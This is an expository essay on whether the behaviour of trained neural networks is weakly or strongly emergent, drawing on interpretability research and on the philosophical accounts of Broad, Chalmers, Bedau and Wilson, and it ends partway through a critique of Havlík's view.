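# Weak and strong emergence in trained neural networks

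## Trained networks, their parts, and the hope of understanding them from below

Roughly, a property of a whole is emergent if it does not follow from the parts in any simple way. Philosophers distinguish strong emergence, in which the property cannot be deduced from the parts even in principle, from weak emergence, in which it can be deduced, but only by following the system's workings step by step. Ant colonies, markets and brains are the usual examples. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers, are a newer and rather unusual example, because their developers have a complete record of the parts, with every number in a trained network stored in a file. Yet nobody can tell what the network will do simply by reading the file. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability hope to change this by working upwards from small pieces, and their prospects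 depend in part on which kind of emergence, if any, trained networks show.

### How a network computes, and how training shapes it

A neural network is a mathematical function, computed in layers, with a very large number of adjustable constants called weights. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The equation for a whole layer is *h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the input to the layer, *W* the table of weights, *b* the biases and *h* the list of activations. The weights stay the same across inputs, while the activations change. A forward pass is one computation through all the layers, from input to output.

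Most present-day language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They alternate with MLP layers, which are made of neurons of the kind just described. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and both kinds of layer update it by adding their results to those numbers. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

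A single forward pass yields only a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, a program uses these probabilities to pick one token (the most likely, or a random draw), appends it to the input and runs the network again. The resulting text is called a rollout. A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whatever the input, but a rollout can take many thousands of passes, each of which depends on tokens produced by earlier passes. If the program draws at random, anyone deriving the rollout would also need to know the results of the draws.

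The weights start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them. The program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it: *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*), where *θ* is the weights, *L* is the loss and *η* is the size of the step. This is called gradient descent, and training consists of a very large number of such steps. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the learning rule, but they do not specify how the network is to reach its results. What a new model can do is "discovered, not designed", in the words of an explainer from CSET,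 a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

### Reverse engineering from the bottom up

Mechanistic interpretability treats a trained network as a program whose source code is missing. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs and that people can barely read, and the architecture to the machine that runs the binary. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) makes the same comparison and concludes that the weights are fundamentally what one has to understand. The most ambitious aim, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), is a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode.

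Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, argues for starting with a network's small pieces, even though the questions people care about concern the whole model's behaviour, because top-down searches mislead too easily. Suppose a researcher suspects that an image classifier contains a detector for dog heads and tests each layer for one. The test will come out positive a layer too early, because detectors for snouts, fur and eyes together already predict a dog's head very accurately. By contrast, claims about a small enough group of connected neurons become questions of mathematics. Olah hopes that claims about whole models could, with enough effort, be broken down into such small claims, much as mathematicians can in principle trace a theorem back to axioms without working at that level every day. He calls almost everything in the note extremely speculative.

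### What counts as a part

Whether behaviour follows from the parts depends on what one takes the parts to be, and the literature offers several candidates.

A single neuron in isolation computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Nothing about a network's behaviour can be inferred from a collection of such neurons alone, because the network contains the same neurons before and after training. In this sense a network's behaviour does go beyond its neurons, but the same is true of a pocket calculator and its transistors.

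Together, the neurons, their weighted connections and the input determine every activation and output, and a computer can calculate them with a forward pass. The weights, wiring and input are the base, the lower-level facts from which the behaviour is to follow. However, this base is nearly useless as a description for human readers, partly because it is so large and partly because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they are active on unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

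Researchers have therefore looked for a better unit and mostly settled on the feature. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. The 2020 essay *Zoom In*, which introduced much of this vocabulary, calls features the fundamental unit of neural networks but labels that claim speculative. Features have proved hard to define exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without committing to any.

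The same paper hypothesizes that features and neurons so often fail to match because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. To test this, Elhage and colleagues made artificial data in which each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress the features into fewer dimensions (*h* = *Wx*) and then recover them (*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)). With five features, two dimensions and features that were always active, the network kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions, which a version without the ReLU never did.

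In one arrangement found in these experiments, two features lie on a single line and point in opposite directions. The stored number is then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and (with the bias at zero) the network recovers the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0, the recovered values are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0.5, then *h* is 0.3 and the recovered values are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. The saving in space is worth the errors as long as the two features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues think it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which superposition could not occur and still found neurons that mixed several features, because a neuron that represents two features imprecisely can give a lower loss than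 one that represents a single feature exactly.

If features do lie in overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions after training. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*ᵢ, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* as a sum of fixed directions *d*ᵢ, each weighted by its *f*ᵢ. The basic training loss is ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*Σ|*f*ᵢ|, where *x̂* is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, and the second penalises every active entry, which pushes the autoencoder to use few directions for each activation. The full set of directions is called a dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to small open models.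 One direction they found was active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the activations, the token whose score fell most was the "s" that follows an apostrophe in words like "let's". Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features after collecting activations on 8 billion data points. Features in this sense are a description that researchers obtain by running the network many times, not part of the base. An estimate of the computation needed to explain a network by its features ought to include those runs.

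The method also works on large models, with limits. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Some were quite abstract, including one that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. The reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues state that their list of features is incomplete and that they lack a rigorous test of whether the features are faithful to the model's computation.

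Completeness matters for enumerative safety, Elhage and colleagues' proposal to support claims about every possible input (for instance, that a model never deliberately deceives) by listing all of the model's features and checking what they do. The proposal presupposes that a network really is made up of features. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic about this, allowing that features might be only a convenient description after the fact. An Alignment Forum essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that the strong version of the claim, which enumerative safety needs, is probably untrue, while weaker versions probably hold.

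A circuit is a set of features, together with the weighted connections between them, that carries out an identifiable part of a network's computation. Elhage and colleagues produced a very small one in a toy experiment, where they trained a network with six neurons to output the absolute value of each of three inputs. For each input *x*, the network used one neuron to compute ReLU(*x*) and another to compute ReLU(−*x*), then added the two, which gives |*x*| for every number. The weights are simple enough that reading them shows what the network does for all inputs. With forty neurons and a hundred inputs, most of them zero at any one time, the network still computed approximate absolute values, but single neurons now served several inputs at once, and inputs no longer generally had their own pair of neurons.

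Researchers mostly trace circuits in large language models for one input at a time. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a serious restriction. Superposition creates connections with no function of their own between features, and these make it harder to find a circuit that holds for the model in general.

The newest candidates are pieces of the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into a sum of very simple matrices, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. They trained this split so that on any given input the model needs only a few of the pieces and the others can be removed in any combination, including combinations picked by an adversarial search to do the most damage. Unlike dictionary features, these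 pieces add up to the base. It remains open whether they are the network's true mechanisms, and Bushnaq and colleagues remark in a footnote that one would first have to accept, philosophically, that networks beyond toy size have true mechanisms.

### Deriving behaviour from the weights and deriving it from the training

All of these candidates describe a finished network. They bear on whether someone can derive the output from the weights and an input, and how much work that takes. Readers can easily confuse this with whether someone could have derived the network's behaviour before training, from the data, the architecture, the learning rule and the random numbers at the start. CSET's explainer moves between the two questions. It calls deep learning emergent first because a network's properties are hard to predict from its parameters, and a few paragraphs later because engineers design only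 the structure and the training algorithm.

In ordinary software, the source code exists before the program first runs and also explains the compiled binary. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that neural networks have nothing like source code between the goal and the parameters. A researcher might therefore explain every weight of a finished network and still have had no way to predict it. Conversely, researchers can already use scaling laws to forecast a language model's average loss from the amount of computing power, data and parameters, without examining the network's internals. Forecasts of particular skills are much less reliable. CSET recounts that in a 2021 forecasting competition, researchers dramatically underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks a year later.

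Training is a computation, so in principle one can derive its result by carrying it out, though this takes far more computation than a forward pass. But weak and strong emergence, as philosophers use the terms, concern a system and its own parts, which in a trained network are the finished weights.

When machine-learning researchers call an ability "emergent", they usually mean that larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to computer science, takes this usage from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. Three-digit addition is a common example. Critics at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear when half-right answers get partial credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the label to reasoning models and to harmful behaviour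 such as deception. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell examine such claims against the concept from complexity science, on which a system has emergent properties when a few higher-level variables can stand in for many detailed mechanisms. That concept, like the philosophers' concepts, concerns levels of description within one system, whereas the scale-based sense compares models of different sizes. Whether an ability improves smoothly or appears abruptly with size therefore does not establish whether it can be derived without running the network, and even an ability that appears abruptly may rest on a circuit simple enough to write down.

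## The definitions of weak and strong emergence

Most philosophical accounts of emergence address the same puzzle, which is how a phenomenon can consist of underlying processes and arise from them, yet be somehow autonomous from them. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) identifies this dependence and this autonomy as the two hallmarks of the phenomena that people call emergent. A tornado, for example, contains only air and water molecules, but it moves and holds together as a single object. It is hard to see how the tornado could be autonomous if its molecules account for everything it does, and any autonomy it did have would seem to come from nothing. Bedau admits that both hallmarks are vague, and much of the disagreement over definitions arises because philosophers make them precise in different ways.

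### Broad: parts, arrangement and laws of composition

C. D. Broad gave an influential early definition of emergence in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Biologists and philosophers were then arguing over whether living bodies differ in kind from lifeless ones. Mechanists held that one could in theory deduce the behaviour of a living body from the physics and chemistry of its ingredients. Some vitalists held that living bodies contain an extra ingredient, the entelechy, which nobody had isolated. Broad described a further possibility, in which two things contain the same kinds of ingredients and differ only in structure, but nobody could deduce the behaviour of the whole from how the ingredients behave elsewhere.

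In his definition, a whole consists of constituents A, B and C in a relation R to each other. All wholes of this kind share certain characteristic properties, and A, B and C can also occur in other kinds of wholes. The characteristic properties are emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge of the properties" that A, B and C have on their own or in other kinds of wholes. A mechanist accepts all of this except the claim that the deduction is impossible.

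Broad's base includes the arrangement of the parts. An earlier formulation in the same chapter explicitly lists the components' "proportions and arrangements in this whole" among the things known to the person making the deduction. A clock is therefore not emergent in his sense, because someone who has never seen one can predict exactly how it will behave if they know how its maker put it together and have learnt the general laws of springs and rigid bodies from other things.

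Even when we know how the parts are arranged, deducing the behaviour of the whole requires a law of composition, a rule for how the behaviours of the parts combine. Broad illustrates this with two taps that fill a tank. If we know how much water each tap delivers per minute when it runs alone, it does not follow logically that together they will deliver the sum. If both draw on the same pipe, less may flow from each, and if one runs hot and the other cold, the volume changes when the water mixes. People rarely notice this extra premise in mechanics, because they have learnt from many other systems that forces combine by vector addition.

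Chemistry, as Broad knew it, had no such general law. Chemists could learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying silver chloride itself, not by studying pure silver and chlorine or their other compounds. Broad still thought that the constituents completely determine the compound's properties, in the sense that every whole made of silver and chlorine in this way has those properties. But as far as anyone knew, the law connecting the constituents to the properties was "unique and ultimate", not a special case of a wider law. He had no doubt that emergence is logically possible but left open whether anything is actually emergent. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* grants that the theory is coherent but disputes that Broad had shown it to be a genuine metaphysical possibility.

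Broad also saw that the answer depends on what counts as a property of a part. If silver's properties include its tendency to form a certain kind of compound with chlorine, anyone who knows them all already knows about silver chloride. But someone could know everything silver does when it is not reacting and still not know the law. Broad thought the two descriptions were equivalent in practice. Later philosophers have raised this kind of difficulty as an objection to strong emergence, and *Emergence's Collapse Problem* examines how it bears on Broad's criterion.

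### Chalmers: not deducible, or merely unexpected

David Chalmers distinguished two concepts that scientists and philosophers were calling "emergence". In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), written for a workshop in Granada, he remarks that the workshop's contributions were about evenly divided between the two. His *Strong and weak emergence* (2006) gave the definitions their standard form. A high-level phenomenon that arises from a low-level domain is strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain", and weakly emergent if truths about it are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain".

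The first definition sets aside human limitations. Chalmers imagines a being with unlimited powers of reasoning and a complete catalogue of physical facts. If this being could not deduce some truth about the whole, the laws of physics would not fully account for that truth, and nature would have to contain further fundamental laws linking the physical facts to it. Chalmers considers consciousness the only clear case. A colour-blind scientist who knew everything physical about brains could apparently not deduce what it is like to see red. Chalmers argues that, if the catalogue also included the facts about consciousness, the being could deduce everything else, including chemistry, biology and economics. Broad's chemical examples would therefore not be strongly emergent.

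What the being can deduce depends on which low-level truths it is given. Chalmers describes an intermediate case in which it knows the low-level laws and the initial conditions, but not what every particle does at every later time. Suppose that special laws came into force whenever the particles formed certain configurations. The being would then predict even the particles' movements wrongly, although a complete record of those movements might still allow it to deduce the high-level facts. Chalmers knows of no compelling evidence for such a case outside consciousness, with the possible exception of measurement in some interpretations of quantum mechanics. The same distinction can be drawn for neural networks, because a full record of all activations during a run is a richer base for deduction than the weights and the input.

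Chalmers's weak emergence depends on what an observer finds interesting and how hard the observer would find the deduction. For this reason, he calls emergence a psychological property in a 1990 note that he appended to the workshop paper. He tries several definitions and comes close to settling on one in which simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting behaviour. He counts neural networks as an example but excludes COBOL programs, because programmers have put the complexity into the arrangement of the machine's operations. Trained networks fit this contrast less neatly than Chalmers suggests, because their units and learning rule are simple but their finished weights contain much specific structure.

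### Bedau: three grades and a definition

*Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 2002) sorts emergent properties into three grades. A property is nominally emergent if it is the kind of property that wholes can have but their parts cannot. For example, a cup of water can be transparent, but a single molecule cannot. This definition includes many uninteresting cases, such as resultant properties, which are easily derived from the parts. The points of a circle have no shape, but anyone who knows that they are all equally far from a given point can derive at once that they form a circle.

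Strong emergence is the most demanding grade in Bedau's scheme. It requires the whole to have irreducible causal powers, including an influence on its own parts beyond the parts' effects on one another. Bedau takes this idea from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor and considers it logically possible, but "uncomfortably like magic" and of no use to science. Chalmers's concept of strong emergence does not require such powers. He allows that consciousness might be impossible to deduce from physical facts and still have no effect on matter, in which case it would be strongly emergent in his sense but not in Bedau's.

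Weak emergence lies in between. Under the 1997 definition, a macrostate *P* of a system *S* with microdynamic *D* is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it "from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". Each of these terms has a technical meaning.

A system is anything that consists of micro-level parts, whose number and identity may change over time. A macrostate is a property of the whole that consists entirely of the states of the parts and their structure. "More than half of the cells are alive" and "this pattern will go on growing for ever" are both macrostates. Macrostates that interest scientists usually leave out detail, as an average does. The microdynamic is the rule that determines the parts' next states from their present states. It is usually local, meaning that what happens to a part depends on its neighbours.

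External conditions are whatever else a derivation needs. In a closed, deterministic system, the only external condition is the initial state. In other systems, external conditions also include any parts or signals that enter from outside and the outcome of each chance event. Bedau can therefore treat macrostates of random systems as derivable. The random draws behind a language model's rollout would be external conditions in this sense.

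To derive a macrostate by simulation, one starts from the initial state, applies the microdynamic repeatedly, and checks at each step whether the macrostate has appeared. The work grows with the length of time simulated, which a shortcut derivation avoids. For example, a formula for the speed of a falling stone takes as much work for the tenth second as for the first. Weak emergence requires that a derivation exists, which excludes strong emergence, and that every derivation is a simulation, which excludes resultant properties.

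Bedau insists that whether a property is weakly emergent does not depend on what people know. A being that calculated enormously faster than any human would still have to go through the steps, even if its answers seemed instantaneous to us. If someone discovered a shortcut for some class of systems, this would change which properties we believe to be weakly emergent, but not which ones are. Claims of weak emergence are very hard to prove because they deny that any shortcut exists, including those that nobody has thought of. Bedau concedes that he has no proof for his own examples but argues that empirical support is enough. Such support is better for a system that many people have tried to predict than for one that few have examined.

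The 2002 paper qualifies the definition in two ways. First, Bedau no longer treats the line between weakly emergent and resultant properties as sharp. Some properties might have a shortcut in principle even though everyone has to simulate them in practice, and others might need an infinitely long simulation. Critics have also questioned what "only by simulation" means, and Bedau returned to the subject in 2008. Second, weak emergence is relative to a choice of levels, so a property may be weakly emergent with respect to one set of parts but not another. Bedau considers this little more than an abstract possibility in practice, but it may matter more for neural networks, because there are several candidates for their parts.

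### A glider and an R pentomino

Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, all the cells update at once according to the number of living cells among their eight neighbours. A living cell stays alive if it has two or three living neighbours and dies otherwise. A dead cell becomes alive if it has exactly three. This rule is the microdynamic, and the starting pattern is the only external condition.

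Some patterns are easy to predict. In a block of two by two living cells, each cell has three living neighbours and survives, while no dead cell around the block has more than two. The block therefore never changes. A row of three living cells turns into a column of three and back again, and keeps doing so. The glider, a pattern of five cells, goes through the following stages (# marks a living cell):

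```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At step 4 the glider has its original shape again, one cell further right and one cell further down. The rule is the same everywhere on the grid and at every step, and the rest of the grid is empty, so the next four steps must repeat the first four from the new position. After 4*n* steps the glider will therefore have moved *n* cells along the diagonal, so working through the first four steps is enough to predict its position after four million.

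The R pentomino also consists of five living cells, in a shape that resembles the letter R. It might grow for ever, for instance by sending out gliders without end. After 100 steps the pattern contains five blocks, a glider and several unstable clusters, among other things. After 150 steps it has three blocks and two gliders, and it is still growing irregularly. No earlier stage recurs, so the argument that worked for the glider does not apply. People learnt that the growth ends by following the pattern until, after 1,103 steps, it settled into a stable state that fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Its later behaviour is easy to derive, because only unchanging and blinking patterns remain. But as far as anyone knows, there is no way to skip the first 1,103 steps, so Bedau concludes that the end of the growth is weakly emergent.

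A computer can run through 1,103 steps of this kind almost instantly, so weakly emergent properties need not be hard to discover. They also need not involve any mystery about the parts. Bedau compares Life with All Life, a rule for the same grid under which every cell is alive at the next step regardless of what happened before. In both games the cells and their rule determine everything, and the only difference is that anyone can state the whole future of All Life at once.

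Conway proved that arrangements of gliders and other patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This result leaves open whether a shortcut exists for a particular pattern such as the R pentomino.

Reliable predictions do not always count as derivations. In a variant of the Game of Life that Bedau calls 2-2 Life, a cell needs exactly two living neighbours to be born or to survive. Almost every starting pattern turns into a chaotic mass that spreads across the grid. Someone who has watched a few runs can confidently predict that a new pattern will spread, but Bedau still classifies the growth as weakly emergent. The prediction rests on experience with earlier runs, whereas a derivation has to lead with certainty from the rule and the starting pattern to the result.

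### The autonomy of weakly emergent properties

In Bedau's account, weakly emergent properties depend entirely on the parts, which make up the whole and cause everything it does. Their autonomy concerns explanation and can be of two kinds. Suppose an irregular pattern in Life happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation is the history of all the individual cells, and the apparent autonomy is just the difficulty of following that history. Now suppose a glider gun, a pattern that sends out gliders at regular intervals, produces the same six gliders. The histories of the cells explain this stream too, but they don't show that many different arrangements of cells are glider guns, and that any of them that fires the same kind of glider would have produced such a stream. Bedau regards regularities of this second kind as a real structure in the world, not just a convenience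 for observers.

Researchers can also test such regularities by experiment without deriving them from the parts. Bedau describes a computer model by Norman Packard in which simulated agents search for resources, reproduce and pass on genes for their behaviour. He and his colleagues added a gene for the mutation rate itself. They expected evolution to push mutation rates to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, where a population can still try out new behaviour without losing what already works. The rates did fall into this range. When the researchers scrambled all the behavioural genes at step 333,333, mutation rates rose, then fell again once the population had recovered. Bedau considers this regularity weakly emergent, but the researchers could state it and predict and test its consequences entirely at the level of the population.

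### Wilson: new powers or fewer powers

Jessica Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), a summary of her 2021 book, defines emergence in terms of causal powers, without reference to deduction. She uses "causal powers" to mean only what a feature contributes to what a thing can bring about. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass, so these two features have different powers.

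Both of Wilson's definitions require that the emergent feature depend on a feature of the parts at the same time. In Strong emergence, the emergent feature must also have at least one fundamentally new power, which is not identical with any power of the base feature. A power that results simply from putting many parts together already belongs to the base, because Wilson takes the base to be a feature of the whole configuration, including the relations between the parts. Like Broad's definition, hers therefore includes the arrangement of the parts.

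In Wilson's Weak emergence, the emergent feature's powers are a proper subset of the base feature's, so it has some of them but not all, and it adds none. For example, the glider gun's exact arrangement of cells contributes to the stream of gliders and also to countless details, such as whether a particular cell is alive at the next step. Being a glider gun, which many arrangements have in common, contributes to the stream but not to all of those details. Wilson chose the two definitions partly to answer the exclusion argument, according to which the parts leave nothing for the whole to cause.

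Her Weak emergence does not depend on whether a shortcut derivation exists. She mentions Bedau's account alongside others, including Broad's, that use epistemic criteria for autonomy, meaning criteria that concern knowledge. Bedau would object that the existence of a shortcut is a formal fact that does not depend on what anyone knows. He is right, but that fact concerns how one can infer the behaviour of the whole, not whether the whole has any powers of its own. The entry on emergent properties in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar tension in Broad, who used an epistemological criterion for what he intended as a metaphysical condition.

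### How the definitions differ

| Definition | Base | What it rules out | Knowledge or the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: emergence | The parts as they behave alone or in other wholes, and their arrangement | Any deduction of the whole's properties, even in theory | The world, with deducibility as the test |
| Chalmers: strong | All truths about the lower level | Any deduction, even in principle | The world, with deducibility as the test |
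| Chalmers: weak | The principles of the lower level | That an observer would expect the result | Knowledge, since it varies with the observer |
| Bedau: nominal | The parts taken singly | That a part could have this kind of property | The world |
| Bedau: weak | The microdynamic and the external conditions | Any derivation except simulation | The world, though Wilson calls the criterion epistemic |
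| Bedau: strong | The parts and their causal powers | That the whole's powers are just the parts' powers combined | The world |
| Wilson: Strong | A feature of the whole configuration of parts | That the base has every power of the emergent feature | The world |
| Wilson: Weak | A feature of the whole configuration of parts | That the emergent feature has every power of the base | The world |

The two senses of "weak" in Chalmers and Bedau are easy to confuse, and Chalmers himself recommends Bedau's 1997 paper as a discussion of the notion he has in mind. The glider shows that they differ. Nothing in the rule of Life mentions movement, and someone who knew only the rule would hardly expect a small pattern to travel across the grid for ever. Chalmers accordingly gives gliders as a clear case of weak emergence without strong emergence. For Bedau, the path of a lone glider is not weakly emergent,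 because four steps and a short argument are enough to derive all of it. (Whether a random starting pattern will soon produce a glider is a different matter, and in most cases he does count that as weakly emergent.)

A property can also be weakly emergent without being surprising. Nobody is surprised that a bread knife can slice a loaf, but Bedau accepts that this ability may well be weakly emergent with respect to the knife's molecules, since there may be no way to derive it from them except by simulation. He does not see this as a flaw, because he expects weak emergence to be very common and only some instances of it to be interesting.

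Chalmers expects strongly emergent phenomena to be weakly emergent in his sense too, since a phenomenon that nobody can deduce will usually be unexpected. But in Bedau's scheme, nothing can be both weakly and strongly emergent.

For a trained network, the most useful combination is Chalmers's definition of strong emergence with Bedau's definition of weak emergence, and the words "strong" and "weak" are best kept for these two when used without qualification. Both definitions concern what one can derive from the base, which here is the network's weights, wiring and input. Any truth about the network's behaviour falls into one of three classes. It is strongly emergent if it does not follow from the base at all, weakly emergent if it follows only by simulation, and resultant if one can derive it by a shortcut.

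Bedau's 1997 paper opens by naming connectionist modelling, an older term for work with neural networks, among the sciences in which weak emergence is commonplace, and his 2002 paper mentions neural networks again. But the examples he works through are Packard's simulated agents and cellular automata such as Life. He does not examine a particular network to see whether its behaviour has a shortcut derivation, and All Life shows that even a system with infinitely many parts may have one.

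## Whether any network behaviour is strongly emergent

A behaviour of a trained network would be strongly emergent if even a reasoner with unlimited time and memory could not deduce it from the weights, the wiring and the input. A short argument suggests that no behaviour meets this condition. Most objections to the argument are about what belongs in the base, the set of facts the reasoner starts from.

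### The argument from fixed computation

A network's weights, architecture and input, the computer's arithmetic and the results of any random draws together determine every activation and output, because every step follows a stated rule and nothing else enters the calculation.

The next premise is that a network's behavioural properties are functions of its outputs. Whether an image classifier labels a certain photograph "cat" depends on a single output, and its accuracy on a thousand photographs depends on how many of a thousand outputs are correct. A universal claim, such as that a language model never produces a certain word, depends on the outputs for every possible input. These inputs are finite in number because the model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. No computer could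 process them all, but strong emergence concerns what one could deduce in principle. "Behaviour" here means only which tokens or labels the network produces for which inputs, and with what probabilities. Descriptions of an answer as true or helpful go beyond this and need separate treatment.

An ideal calculator can carry out any finite calculation, given the rule and the starting values. A forward pass is a finite series of simple operations, and a rollout of limited length is a finite series of forward passes. The calculator could therefore deduce every output, and from the outputs every behavioural property, so none of these properties is strongly emergent.

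The argument does not establish how much work the deduction takes or whether it would help anyone understand the network better. It applies equally to a spreadsheet. But Broad took emergence seriously in chemistry because there was no general law of composition, and that reason does not apply to neural networks. Engineers wrote the law for a network, and it is the same for every unit of a given type.

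Chalmers reached the same verdict on networks in *Thoughts on emergence* (1990), a note he first posted to an online discussion group. His core examples of what people call emergence are the Game of Life, evolution, connectionist networks and an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. In all four, he says, one can deduce the emergent properties from the low-level ones, "perhaps with great difficulty" and perhaps with the help of the initial conditions. He wrote that there was "not the slightest evidence" for properties that nobody could deduce, with the possible exception of consciousness. By 2002 he had softened this to "little evidence".

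### Two units that compute exclusive-or

A very small network shows how a whole can do something that none of its units does, although the weights entail it. Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. The following network computes it with two hidden units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
*y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
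|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts how many inputs are 1, and the second detects whether both are. No single unit of this kind could compute exclusive-or, whatever its weights. Suppose ReLU(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*) computes it. For the unit to output 0 when both inputs are 0, the bias *b* must be zero or negative. For it to output 1 when only one input is 1, *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must both equal 1. When both inputs are 1, the sum is *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* = 2 − *b*, so the unit outputs at least 2, but exclusive-or requires 0.

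Exclusive-or is therefore nominally emergent in this network, since the whole has a property that its units cannot have. It is also a resultant property, because it can be derived in four lines of arithmetic. Chalmers uses exclusive-or, filing cabinets and decks of cards as examples to show that defining emergence as "properties that the parts lack" includes far too much. He calls the properties of exclusive-or an obvious consequence of the properties of its parts, though strictly speaking they follow from the parts and the connections between them. If the weight on *h*₂ is −1 instead of −2, the same two units compute ordinary "or", which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. If the output is *h*₂ alone, they compute "and".

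The weights also entail behaviour that an engineer who wanted only a table for zeros and ones might never have considered. For example, we can deduce from them that if both inputs are 0.5, then *h*₁ is 1, *h*₂ is 0 and the output is 1.

### Havlík's case for irreducibility

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite view. One of his examples is grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to handle new examples correctly long after memorising its training examples. He denies that anyone could deduce such an ability from a detailed description of each neuron's activity, "in principle and even more so in practice". An ability such as recognising cats, he argues, belongs to the model as a whole, because no single neuron or layer contains it. Nonlinear functions also make the system extremely sensitive to small changes. He calls the neurons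 and the abilities "symmetrically irreducible" because no analytical method leads from one level to the other in either direction. He sees the same pattern in physics, where philosophers still dispute whether one can derive thermodynamics from the statistics of molecules without assuming something from the macroscopic theory.

Whether Havlík is right depends on what the base includes, which he describes differently in different places. His most general claim is that nobody can deduce a model's capabilities from the behaviour of individual neurons. If the base consists of neurons in isolation, this is true but unremarkable, since the same holds for a calculator's transistors. The two units above serve equally well for exclusive-or, "or" and "and", so their individual behaviour doesn't determine which of these the network computes. Even Broad included the arrangement of the parts in the base.

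A description of each neuron's activity could also mean a record of all activations during a number of runs. Such a record contains the outputs for the inputs it covers but may not determine the outputs for other inputs. In the exclusive-or network, *h*₂ is 0 for the first three inputs in the table. Because a record of those three runs leaves out the weight on *h*₂, it is compatible with any value of that weight, and hence with any output for the fourth input.

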